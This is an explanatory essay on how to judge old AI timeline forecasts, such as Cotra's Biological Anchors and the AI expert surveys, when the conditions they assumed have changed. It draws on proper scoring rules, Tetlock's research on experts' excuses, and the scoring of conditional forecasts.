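# Judging old AI forecasts when the world they assumed has changed

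## What does it mean to judge a forecast whose world has changed?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions about what machines will be able to do and when, usually with a date or a probability attached. Many look decades ahead, so they depend on assumptions, stated or not, about how much computing power developers will be able to buy, how much money investors will put in, what governments will permit, and which research methods will work. These conditions usually change before the predicted date. Anyone judging a missed forecast then has to decide how much of the error was the forecaster's fault and how much was due to later events.

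In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train an AI that matches human abilities, partly by comparison with the human brain. Her report, Biological Anchors, gave a median date (the date by which she thought the odds were even) of 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, has since grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she expected. Over five years, effective compute would increase 140,000-fold at the higher rate and 600-fold at the lower one.

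Alexander thinks the model was good but its forecast failed because one number was badly estimated. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects this defence: "The proof of a forecast is in whether it was correct." Both sides treat the forecast as a miss, although 2050 is still more than twenty years off. So far, the change has mostly been in the opinion of other forecasters, who by early 2026 had largely settled on dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

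### Conditions, stated and unstated

Part of the disagreement is about what kind of statement a forecast is. An unconditional forecast gives the probability that something will happen, allowing for everything that might affect it, including wars and recessions. A conditional forecast gives the probability that something will happen if a stated condition holds, so it can't be scored if the condition fails. A tacit assumption is something the forecaster relied on but did not state as a condition.

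Simple arithmetic connects the first two. Write E for the event and C for the condition:

P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)

A forecaster might give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date if science continues undisturbed. If they also think there is a 20% chance of a disturbance, and that a disturbance would rule out human-level AI by that date, their unconditional forecast is 40%. Both numbers reflect what the forecaster believes, but quoting the 50% without its condition makes their overall forecast seem higher than it is.

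The large surveys of AI experts include such a condition. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a questionnaire from 2012 and 2013 that told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The research group AI Impacts used the same words in its *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (2016) and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), used them too. A 2011 survey had a narrower condition, that no global catastrophe halted progress.

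In the 2023 survey, only one of two very similar questions included the condition that science continues without major disruption. That question asked one group of respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the surveyors call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. The other question asked a different group when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2116. In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) allowed that respondents' fear of a major disruption to science might conceivably explain the gap.

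The assumption that science continues undisturbed probably explains only part of the gap between the answers. Suppose respondents would give HLMI an 80% chance by 2116 under that assumption. To lower that to 50% without it, they would have to expect a nearly 40% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent HLMI for the whole period. Few respondents seem likely to expect that. Other differences between the questions may matter more. For example, respondents had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering the occupations question. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap.

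The wording also covers only negative disruption, which affects scoring. If HLMI arrives late because a war wrecked the world's laboratories, respondents can fairly say that their condition failed. They cannot say this if it arrives early because of unexpected investment, since that is not a negative disruption. A treaty that halted large training runs is a less clear case. It would disrupt AI, but the questionnaires do not specify whether it would count as a disruption to "human scientific activity".

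Cotra's forecast had no such clause. She forecast the growth of computing explicitly, estimating algorithmic progress, chip prices and spending as components of her model. Her tacit assumptions were more basic. Alexander mentions one that nearly every forecast shares, that no meteor hits the Earth first. A model can also leave out more ordinary delays. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a model's dates alongside its author's all-things-considered view, partly because the model omits delays from outside causes. The model's dates therefore shouldn't be scored as the author's own forecast.

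### Popper on prediction and prophecy

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), the philosopher Karl Popper drew a related distinction between conditional predictions and unconditional prophecies. Ordinary scientific predictions, he held, are conditional. For example, water will boil if it is heated, and a black market will develop if shortages are combined with price controls and weak punishment. An unconditional prophecy is a claim that something will happen, with no conditions attached. Scientists can sometimes make one by adding to a conditional prediction the statement that its conditions are met, as when a doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever says that a rash is coming. But Popper thought this worked over long periods only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*). Astronomers can predict eclipses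 because the solar system is such a system, but modern society is not one.

A long-range AI forecast like Cotra's has two parts. The first is a conditional claim that developers with a given amount of effective compute can train an AI with a given ability. The second is a prediction of when they will have that compute. Either can be wrong while the other is right. Popper would have expected trouble with the second because it extends trends, which can change or reverse when the conditions behind them change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view. He also argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. Better algorithms are a form of future knowledge, and Alexander traces most of Cotra's error to them.

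Popper aimed his argument at Marxists and others who believed that history follows a set course, and it applies less strongly to people who state probabilities. A forecaster who spreads her probabilities over several decades is claiming to know roughly how ignorant she is, rather than claiming that society is as predictable as the solar system. Her claim can still be false, and there are scores for testing it.

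### What can change

Changes in a forecast's inputs, such as compute, spending and algorithms, can affect how it should be judged. Effective compute is one example, though how surprising its growth has been depends on whose estimates one uses. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, an update of a related model by Tom Davidson, puts growth at about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original. Policy changes can also affect a forecast. For example, a government might ban the export of chips that a forecaster had assumed every developer could buy.

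The third is a change in the target itself, which is easy to miss because the label often stays the same. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In the AI Impacts surveys, HLMI means machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, adds a further definition based on almost all economically relevant tasks, and uses HLMI to abbreviate both human-level and high-level machine intelligence. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 in the 2012–13 survey, and the corresponding combined forecast in 2016 was 2061. Because the 2016 definition was more demanding, the later date does not by itself show that experts had become more pessimistic.

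Something similar may have happened to Cotra's forecast. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) forecast "transformative AI", but Alexander and others now discuss it as a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The two may arrive together. If they don't, the resolution (the ruling on what happened, against which a forecast is scored) will depend on which one the judge has in mind.

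### Turning a forecast into a score

Once a question has resolved, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The simplest rule awards the probability given to whatever happened, so 80% on a correct answer scores 0.8. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, uses a die to show that this rule rewards exaggeration. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80.

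A proper scoring rule removes that temptation because a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. The two rules that matter most here, the Brier score and the log score, are both proper. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For yes-or-no questions it is never above zero, and higher is better.

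The Brier score is proper, which means your expected penalty is smallest when you state the probability you believe. If you believe the chance is p and say q, your expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The slope of this expression as q varies is 2(q − p), which is zero only when q equals p, so the expected score is lowest there.

One example close to the puzzle is whether human-level AI will arrive by 2030. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that it would arrive as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Here is how three possible answers would fare.

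| Stated chance | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if not | Log score if it happens | Log score if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |

The two scores diverge at the bottom of the table. If the AI arrives, a forecast of 1% gets a slightly larger Brier penalty than a forecast of 10%, but twice the log penalty. Choosing a score therefore involves judging how bad it is to nearly rule out something that then happens. For a forecast spread over many possible dates, Metaculus uses the logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual date.

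Excusing misses can make a proper scoring rule improper. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance of happening, and knows that sympathetic judges will discard half of such misses because "the world changed" but will count every hit. She then minimizes her expected Brier penalty by saying 75% instead of 60%. The judges still use the Brier score, but their exclusions reward her for overstating her belief, and this can happen without anyone being dishonest. Metaculus makes a similar point about time, which is that each day in a forecaster's average must have equal weight, or at least a weight settled in advance.

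Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of forty events and four happen, she is well calibrated at that level. If twelve happen, she was far too sure that they wouldn't. A calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily useful. Someone who announces the average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Assessing calibration also requires many forecasts. A single forecast about the arrival of human-level AI can receive a Brier score, but it can't show whether the forecaster is calibrated, and Metaculus warns that scores on single questions carry little information.

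### Accurate, reasonable, trustworthy

People who argue about old forecasts tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the forecast was accurate, whether it was reasonable when it was made, and whether we should trust its author next time.

A forecast's accuracy depends on how the question resolved and how the forecast scored, whatever the forecaster's reasons were. Its reasonableness depends on the evidence and methods available at the time. Someone who gives a fair die a one-in-six chance of showing a six has made no mistake, but gets a poor score if a six comes up. Popper noted that the opposite can also happen, since a prophecy based on a dream may come true by accident.

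The evidence on whether Cotra's forecast was reasonable is mixed. She called the report a draft and warned that its quantitative estimates were "very much in flux". She also wrote, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that of the four main components of her model she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her candor makes the error easier to forgive, but she had also given the least attention to the component that caused most of it.

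How much to trust a forecaster depends on both of the other questions, and also on her wider record, whether the same error is likely to recur, and how she responds when the evidence changes. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. That doesn't improve the score of her 2020 forecast, but it is a fair reason to take her next one seriously.

Much of the dispute seems easier to resolve once the questions are separated. Alexander concedes that the bottom line was wrong but defends the method. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* starts with the forecast's accuracy, but it grants that a good forecaster can be unlucky, and its case against Cotra relies heavily on criticism of her method. One of her yardsticks was all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution, most of it in nematode worms, and the reply treats this as a sign that the reasoning had already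 lost touch with reality. That complaint would have been fair in 2020, before anyone knew how fast computing would grow, and it would still be fair if human-level AI arrived in exactly 2050.

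## When is "the world changed" a fair defence?

Forecasters were using "the world changed" as a defence decades before anyone argued about Biological Anchors. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on world politics, waited for events to settle them, and went back to the experts who had been wrong. Many thought they had been nearly right. Some had a point, so a judge who rejects every excuse will be unfair to some good forecasters. But accepting excuses case by case will end up rewarding bad forecasting.

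### How experts explain their misses

Tetlock reported some of his early results in a 1998 paper, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses*. A close-call counterfactual is a claim that history almost went another way. The paper's subtitle, "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right", sums up its two studies.

Study 1 was about the past. Some scholars of world politics believe that states will combine against any state that threatens to become too powerful, so Hitler was bound to lose. Tetlock presented them with possibilities that challenged this view, for example that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept bombing British airbases and radar stations. Experts who held a theory were more resistant than other experts to possibilities that threatened it. In this and related work, they more often said that the small change would have made no difference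 in the end, and seldom denied that it could have happened.

In Study 2, experts made five-year forecasts about the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada, and those whose forecasts were wrong found close calls much more believable. Those who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian tended to say that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded, and that they would have been right if it had. Experts who had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or become harsher tended to say that this might well have happened if two exceptional people, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela, had not been in charge. Experts also said that they were right about the direction but wrong about the timing, or that politics is too unpredictable for a miss to count against them.

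Tetlock wanted to know who used these defences most, so he measured the experts' "need for closure", meaning how much they wanted a settled answer and how firmly they held on to it. They rated eight statements on a nine-point scale, including "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways". He also asked them whether the 20th century had to be as violent as it was, and two raters graded how far each answer weighed opposing causes. The two measures gave similar results, so he combined them. Experts with a high need for closure were the most willing to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened their theories, and the most willing to accept such claims when they rescued their forecasts.

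In related work published in 1999, Tetlock also found that the more confident experts had been in a forecast, the more they defended it after it failed. Experts who strongly defended a failed forecast tended to stay as confident as before, while the others became less confident.

Any particular defence may still be true, and Tetlock warned against treating them all as bias. The coup might have succeeded. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995, so anyone who had predicted that Canada would break up could fairly say it nearly happened. The evidence of bias is the overall pattern, because the same people can't be right to think that history was nearly inevitable when it went as they predicted and a matter of luck when it didn't.

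Even a real close call doesn't excuse every wrong forecast. If the Soviet coup had a 40% chance of success, that would vindicate someone who had given the hardliners 40% but not someone who had given them 90%, because a close call is evidence that the right probability was somewhere in the middle. The defence therefore helps confident forecasters least, though they were the most inclined to use it.

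### What happens if the judge gives credit

Tetlock later tested whether forecasters who used these defences would still score badly once he adjusted their scores to allow for them. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) draws on 82,361 forecasts by 284 people whose professions included commenting or advising on politics and economics (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). A typical question had three possible answers, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. The experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10 (Collins, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*).

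The book divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are quicker to doubt them. The foxes' forecasts were better, although simple statistical rules beat both groups. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, LeCompte lists seven defences that experts used after a wrong forecast and notes that hedgehogs relied on them more than foxes did.

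Two of the seven defences are versions of "the world changed": the forecast wasn't fairly tested (because its conditions never held, for example), or an unlikely shock came from outside. In two more, the forecaster claims partial credit because the forecast almost came true or will come true later. In another two, the forecaster says the miss means little, either because the future is hopelessly unpredictable or because they had bad luck. The last is that the forecaster made the right mistake, because erring in the other direction would have been worse. That may be a good reason for having acted on the forecast, but it doesn't affect whether the forecast was accurate.

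It is strange for a forecaster to appeal to unpredictability after the event, because if the future was hopelessly unpredictable, the forecaster shouldn't have been confident. Collins notes that people who began the study thinking they were good at forecasting sounded like radical sceptics by the end.

LeCompte summarizes several scoring adjustments that Tetlock tried. Extra credit for bold forecasts that came true didn't make up for the hedgehogs' bold forecasts that failed. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions helped both groups, but the hedgehogs still didn't catch up. Allowing for disputes about what had happened didn't help the hedgehogs, because foxes disputed the outcomes about as often. Partial credit for near misses narrowed the gap, since hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly large credits closed it.

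For example, suppose a bold forecaster gave an event an 80% chance, a cautious one gave it 10%, and it didn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.01. If a judge decides that the event came close enough to count as 0.3 of an event, their scores become 0.25 and 0.04. The bold forecaster's score improves a lot but is still much worse than the cautious one's, and the two draw level only if the judge counts the near miss as 0.45 of an event.

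That calculation gives the credit to both forecasters, as a fair judge would have to. According to Collins, though, the experts commonly said that a near miss shouldn't count against them, but almost none of them made the same allowance for other people whose predictions had failed.

Tetlock's adjustments apply to averages over thousands of forecasts, so they can't settle whether one person's excuse is good. They do make it hard to believe that hedgehogs were as accurate as foxes and were just unlucky in how Tetlock scored them. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner told John Cochrane, an economist who had defended hedgehogs, that each of his defences had already been discussed in the book or in a later symposium.

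Excuses also seem to get in the way of learning. Bayes' theorem is a rule for how far new evidence should move a belief. Hedgehogs moved 80% as far as the theorem required after a correct forecast but only 19% as far after a wrong one, because they mostly explained away their failures. Foxes moved about equally far in both cases, 60% after a correct forecast and 59% after a wrong one.

### The forecaster's dilemma

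People often check a forecast only after something dramatic has happened. In 2009 an earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, though Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press sought out economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior foresight.

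*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that if judges look only at the cases where something extreme happened, the best strategy is always to predict something extreme. Skilled forecasters must then choose between saying what they believe and looking good.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. The outcomes averaged zero, and about two-thirds of them fell between −1 and 1. One forecaster knew the predictable part and stated it, which is the best anyone could do. A second did not know it and always forecast zero. A third, the extremist, knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to it every time.

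| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always says zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all the cases, the extremist is ten times worse than the best possible forecaster, but the extremist does better on the 5% with the largest outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1. They are so large mostly because of noise, so the best possible predictions for them average only about 0.7. The extremist's predictions average about 3.2, which is too high but closer to the actual outcomes.

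Stating full probability distributions doesn't solve the problem. When the forecasters did that, the extremist's average log score over all cases was −5.90, against −1.22 for the best possible forecaster. On the largest 5% of cases, the extremist again scored better, with −1.88 against −2.30. The log score stops being proper when the judge uses the outcomes to choose which forecasts to look at.

How much this matters depends on how predictable the subject is. Lerch and colleagues found that the extremist beat the best forecaster on extreme cases only when noise was a large share of the total variation. Long-range AI forecasts are probably in the noisy group, so the danger is serious for them. After several years of very fast progress, for example, people naturally look up who predicted it. Some of those forecasters understood something that others missed, but some may predict fast progress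 every year. To tell them apart, we have to count the years when they predicted fast progress and it didn't come.

The remedy is to group forecasts by what the forecaster predicted rather than by what happened. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains this with supermarket sales. If the items that a shop expected to sell ten of did sell ten on average, its forecasts at that level are sound. If the shop looks only at items that sold none, it will find that it overestimated every one, because a sales forecast can't be below zero. Similarly, if we look only at AI milestones that haven't arrived, everyone who gave them more than a 0% chance looks too optimistic, including people whose 20% was exactly right. It is fairer to take everything that a forecaster put at 20% and check whether about a fifth of it happened.

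A judge who cares most about extreme events can also use a scoring rule designed for them. One such rule applies the usual log score when the outcome is extreme. When the outcome is ordinary, it penalises forecasters according to the probability they gave to an extreme one. Lerch and colleagues found that the best possible forecaster again ranked first under rules of this kind. Even a judge interested mainly in disasters therefore has to count the false alarms.

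### What an excuse is worth

Excusing a miss is another way of choosing which forecasts to count based on their outcomes. We can calculate the resulting distortion exactly.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p. If the event happens, the judge scores the forecast as usual. If it doesn't happen, there is a chance e that the judge will accept an excuse and discard the forecast. The forecaster reports a probability q. Using the Brier score, and counting a discarded forecast as no penalty, the expected penalty is:

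p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)(1 − e)q²

The factor (1 − e) is the share of misses that still count. As q varies, the slope of this expression is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)(1 − e)q. Setting that to zero gives the report with the smallest expected penalty:

q = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − e))

If the judge accepts no excuses, e is zero and the forecaster does best by reporting p, their honest probability. If the judge excuses every miss, the forecaster does best by reporting 100%, whatever they believe. Here are some values in between.

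| What the forecaster believes | Best report if half of misses are excused | Best report if 90% of misses are excused |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% |
| 60% | 75% | 94% |

This is a special case of a result that Lerch and colleagues describe. If a judge multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters do best by reporting their true probabilities multiplied by the same weights and rescaled to add up to 100%. Here the weight is 1 for an event and 1 − e for a non-event. A similar distortion can arise when the date of an event determines how many days of forecasts count.

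The rewards for exaggeration can be large. If a forecaster believes an event is 30% likely and the judge excuses 90% of misses, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.15, while a forecast of 81% has one of 0.06. If the judge counted every case, the expected penalties would be 0.21 for the honest forecast and 0.47 for the exaggerated one, which is much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

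This can do harm even if forecasters don't know the formula. If the public forgives most failed predictions of imminent breakthroughs but remembers the successful ones, people who sincerely give high probabilities will gain standing over well-calibrated forecasters.

The bias would run the other way for Biological Anchors. Critics fault Ajeya Cotra's forecast for putting human-level AI too late, so her defenders want to excuse misses where AI arrives earlier than forecast. If a judge discards half of the cases where an event happens and counts all the cases where it doesn't, someone who believes the event has a 30% chance should report 18%. Excusing forecasts that were too slow therefore encourages forecasters to predict later dates.

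What if the judge excuses hits as well? Let h be the share of hits that the judge discards and m the share of misses. The best report is then:

q = p(1 − h) / (p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − m))

When h and m are equal, they cancel out and the best report is p again. So discarding forecasts is harmless if it removes hits and misses at the same rate, as it would if the judge decided whether to discard each forecast by tossing a coin.

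Real shocks rarely work like that. Take the first section's forecaster, who gives human-level AI a 50% chance by some date if nothing disturbs science, but 40% overall because of a 20% risk of a disturbance. A judge who discards every case with a disturbance will discard a third of the misses and none of the hits, and the formula then gives a best report of 50%. That is also the forecaster's honest estimate of how likely human-level AI is if no disturbance occurs. So the judge's policy is fair to a forecaster who was estimating that, but it gives too much credit to one who claimed to allow for everything. Forecasters therefore have to make clear which kind of forecast they are making before the outcome is known.

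### The case for lenience

The best argument for accepting "the world changed" as a defence is that history happens only once. The forum post *what is a good prediction* uses the example of a sports match. In hindsight, the ideal bet was everything on the winning team, but nobody could know the winner beforehand. The best bet at that point was the one that matched each team's real chance of winning. A forecaster who gave the eventual loser a 70% chance may have been exactly right.

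It is hard to tell skill from luck using the score on a single question. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and an honest forecaster says 30% while an exaggerator says 80%. The exaggerator gets the better Brier score whenever the event happens, which is 30% of the time. Over ten independent questions of the same kind, the exaggerator has the better average score only about 5% of the time. But forecasts about AI are seldom independent. If ten of them all depend on whether investors keep paying for larger data centres, they may all succeed or fail together, and then ten questions are not much more informative than one.

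Tschoegl and Armstrong point out that events look more obvious in hindsight than they did beforehand. Forecasters who were wrong therefore look more foolish than they were, and correct forecasts look like ones anyone could have made.

Tschoegl and Armstrong also defend hedgehogs by arguing that a forecast can be useful even if it usually turns out wrong. Tschoegl, who spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank's clients, noticed that fund managers consulted several forecasters, partly to learn how widely opinions varied. He and Armstrong describe this as talking to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. The hedgehogs show the extremes of what might happen, and they would be less useful if they moved towards the consensus. Tetlock's results give this some support. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the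 average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme errors cancelled out.

These are good reasons to be slow to condemn a forecaster, but weaker reasons to change the score. Luck helps forecasters as well as hurting them, and a proper scoring rule works because good and bad luck balance out over many forecasts. Removing only the bad luck would bias the score in forecasters' favour. It is better to leave the score alone and draw only a modest conclusion from it.

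A judge also cannot score forecasters against the true chances, because nobody observes those, even afterwards. According to the same post, its ideal is usually impractical for judging actual predictions. A forecaster who misses can always blame bad luck. Sometimes that is true, but the only way to find out is to look at the reasoning and at the rest of the forecaster's record.

### Tests for a fair defence

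The problems with excuses suggest four tests. A defence that passes all of them is a fair reason not to score a forecast, but never a reason to count a miss as a hit, because if the condition the forecast assumed failed, nobody found out whether the forecast would have come true.

**The forecaster must have stated the condition beforehand.** Otherwise we can't tell whether the forecast was conditional, and the forecaster can choose whichever reading turns out better. The large expert surveys pass this test, but Cotra's 2050 median doesn't. The test applies even to assumptions that everyone shares, such as that no meteor hits the Earth. Counting such an unlikely event against forecasters who left it out does them almost no harm on average. The test matters much only when the unstated risk was large, and in that case the forecaster should have mentioned it.

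**Someone can check the condition without looking at the outcome.** "No country bans training runs above a stated size before 2030" is a good condition, because a person who knew the laws but nothing about the state of AI could say whether it held. "The field keeps its momentum" is a bad one, because if human-level AI is late, people will cite the delay as their main evidence that the field lost momentum. The surveys' condition, no "major negative disruption" to science, is somewhere between. A world war would count as a major disruption, but a judge who knows that the forecast failed may be quicker to call a recession or a chip shortage major too. One safeguard is to have somebody rule on the condition before the main question resolves.

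**The defence must apply to successful forecasts as well as failed ones.** A judge who discards forecasts that failed because governments restricted chips must also discard forecasts that succeeded despite the restrictions. Forecasting sites do this when they annul a conditional question whose condition wasn't met, which voids every forecast on it, including those that looked good. Judges should also apply the same rule to every forecaster. If an unexpected investment boom excuses someone who expected AI in 2050, then someone who expected it in 2030 without foreseeing the boom shouldn't get full credit for being right. Tetlock's experts clearly broke this rule when they claimed near misses for themselves but hardly ever allowed them to rivals.

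**The change wasn't part of what the forecast claimed to foresee.** If algorithms improved much faster than Cotra estimated, that is an error in her forecast, so it can't excuse the forecast as an outside event might. Scott Alexander's defence of the rest of her model may be right, but it doesn't change the score. A forecaster who had written "if algorithms improve at this rate, then 2050" could use the defence, because the rate would have been a condition rather than a prediction. The Soviet experts' appeal to the failed coup has the same weakness, because whether hardliners could take and hold power was a large part of what they had been asked to predict.

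Few existing forecasts will pass all four tests, mainly because few of them stated their conditions. Future forecasters can easily avoid this problem by publishing three probabilities instead of one. The forecaster in the example above would give 20% for a disturbance, 50% for human-level AI if no disturbance occurs, and 40% for human-level AI overall. If a war then stops AI research, a judge can void the 50% and score the other two. The forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.16 for the 40%, and 0.64 for giving the disturbance only a 20% chance.

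## How is a conditional forecast scored?

The usual way to score a conditional forecast comes from betting. In a Paris lecture published in 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained conditional probability through a bet that one event will happen if another does. The bettor wins if both events happen, and loses if the condition holds but the predicted event doesn't. If the condition fails, the bet is off and everyone gets their money back. According to Baratgin's *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, de Finetti also built a logic on this idea, in which "if C, then Y" is true, false or void, and always void when C is false.

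A judge can treat forecasts the same way, scoring them if the condition holds and annulling them if it doesn't.

### Why annulment rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster thinks the condition has probability c, and that the event has probability p if the condition holds. She reports q. Under the Brier score, counting an annulled forecast as no penalty, her expected penalty is:

c × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

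The part in square brackets is the ordinary expected Brier score, which is lowest when q equals p. Multiplying it by c shrinks the expected penalty but doesn't move its lowest point, so she does best by reporting p, however likely she thinks the condition is. The argument holds only if c is above zero and her report doesn't affect c. Unlike an excuse for a miss, annulment also removes forecasts that would have looked good.

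Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, apply the same rule by refunding buyers if the condition isn't met. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives the example of a contract on whether Dynomight will come out against aspartame by 2027, conditional on Dynomight giving up the pseudonym. If Dynomight stays pseudonymous, someone who bought the contract for $0.12 gets the $0.12 back. If Dynomight gives up the pseudonym, the contract pays $1 if Dynomight comes out against aspartame by 2027 and nothing otherwise. The buyer's expected profit is c × (p − 0.12), where c is the probability that the condition is met and p is the probability of the event if it is. The contract is therefore worth buying whenever p is above 12%, even if the condition is unlikely.

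Metaculus asks conditional questions in pairs. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion in market value by 2025. Forecasters gave this a 56% chance if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the market by March 2024, and 44% if it didn't. If Bing didn't reach 5% and Alphabet still fell below $1 trillion, Metaculus would annul the 56% forecast and score the 44% forecast like any other, for a Brier penalty of 0.31.

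Asking for a pair of conditional forecasts can reveal disagreements that wouldn't show up in answers to a single question. If Bing had a 25% chance of reaching 5%, those two forecasts would imply an overall probability of 47%. Someone who thought Bing made no difference to Alphabet might also say 47%, so the two forecasters would seem to agree if they were asked only for the overall probability.

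### Foreseeing the world and foreseeing what follows

Annulment doesn't show whether the forecaster saw the change coming. The log score can cover that too, because the probability that the condition C and the event Y both happen is the probability of C multiplied by the probability of Y given C. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log P(C and Y) = log P(C) + log P(Y | C)

The first term measures how well the forecaster predicted that the condition C would hold, and the second measures how well they predicted the outcome given C. If C fails, the second term drops out and the score is log P(not C).

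Suppose forecaster A gives a 10% chance to a slowdown in AI development, and forecaster B gives it 50%. Both give the same AI milestone a 70% chance of arriving on time if there is no slowdown.

| What happens | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown (milestone forecast void) | −2.30 | −0.69 |
| No slowdown, milestone arrives | −0.11 − 0.36 = −0.46 | −0.69 − 0.36 = −1.05 |
| No slowdown, milestone doesn't arrive | −0.11 − 1.20 = −1.31 | −0.69 − 1.20 = −1.90 |

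If the slowdown happens, A can fairly ask the judge to void the 70% forecast, but A still takes a large penalty for having thought a slowdown so unlikely. If it doesn't happen, A beats B by 0.59 whether or not the milestone is reached, because both made the same forecast about the milestone.

The total is still a proper score, because the three rows cover every possible outcome and a forecaster's score in each row is the logarithm of the probability they gave to that row. Adding a Brier score for the condition to a Brier score for the conditional forecast also gives a proper score, but it doesn't equal the Brier score for the two events together.

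If the real chance of a slowdown was below about 27%, A's 10% would score better on average than B's 50%, whether or not one happened this time.

Separating the two parts matters because people may disagree mostly about one of them. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others to forecast the US economy under three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The respondents also gave each scenario a probability.

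The researchers then divided the variance in the economists' forecasts of 2030 growth by source. Most of it came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how fast AI would improve accounted for 0.3% of the total, while disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1%. Scoring only the scenario probabilities would therefore miss most of what the economists disagreed about.

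### Why an unconditional forecast can't be voided

An unconditional forecast already allows for the condition failing. Suppose A and B both think the milestone has a 20% chance of arriving on time if there is a slowdown. Their unconditional forecasts are then:

A: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%

B: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

If a slowdown comes and the milestone is late, A's Brier penalty is 0.42 and B's is 0.20. A can't use the slowdown as a reason to void the 65% forecast, because A had already lowered it from 70% to allow for one. A lowered it only slightly because A thought a slowdown was unlikely, and the score penalises A for that judgment.

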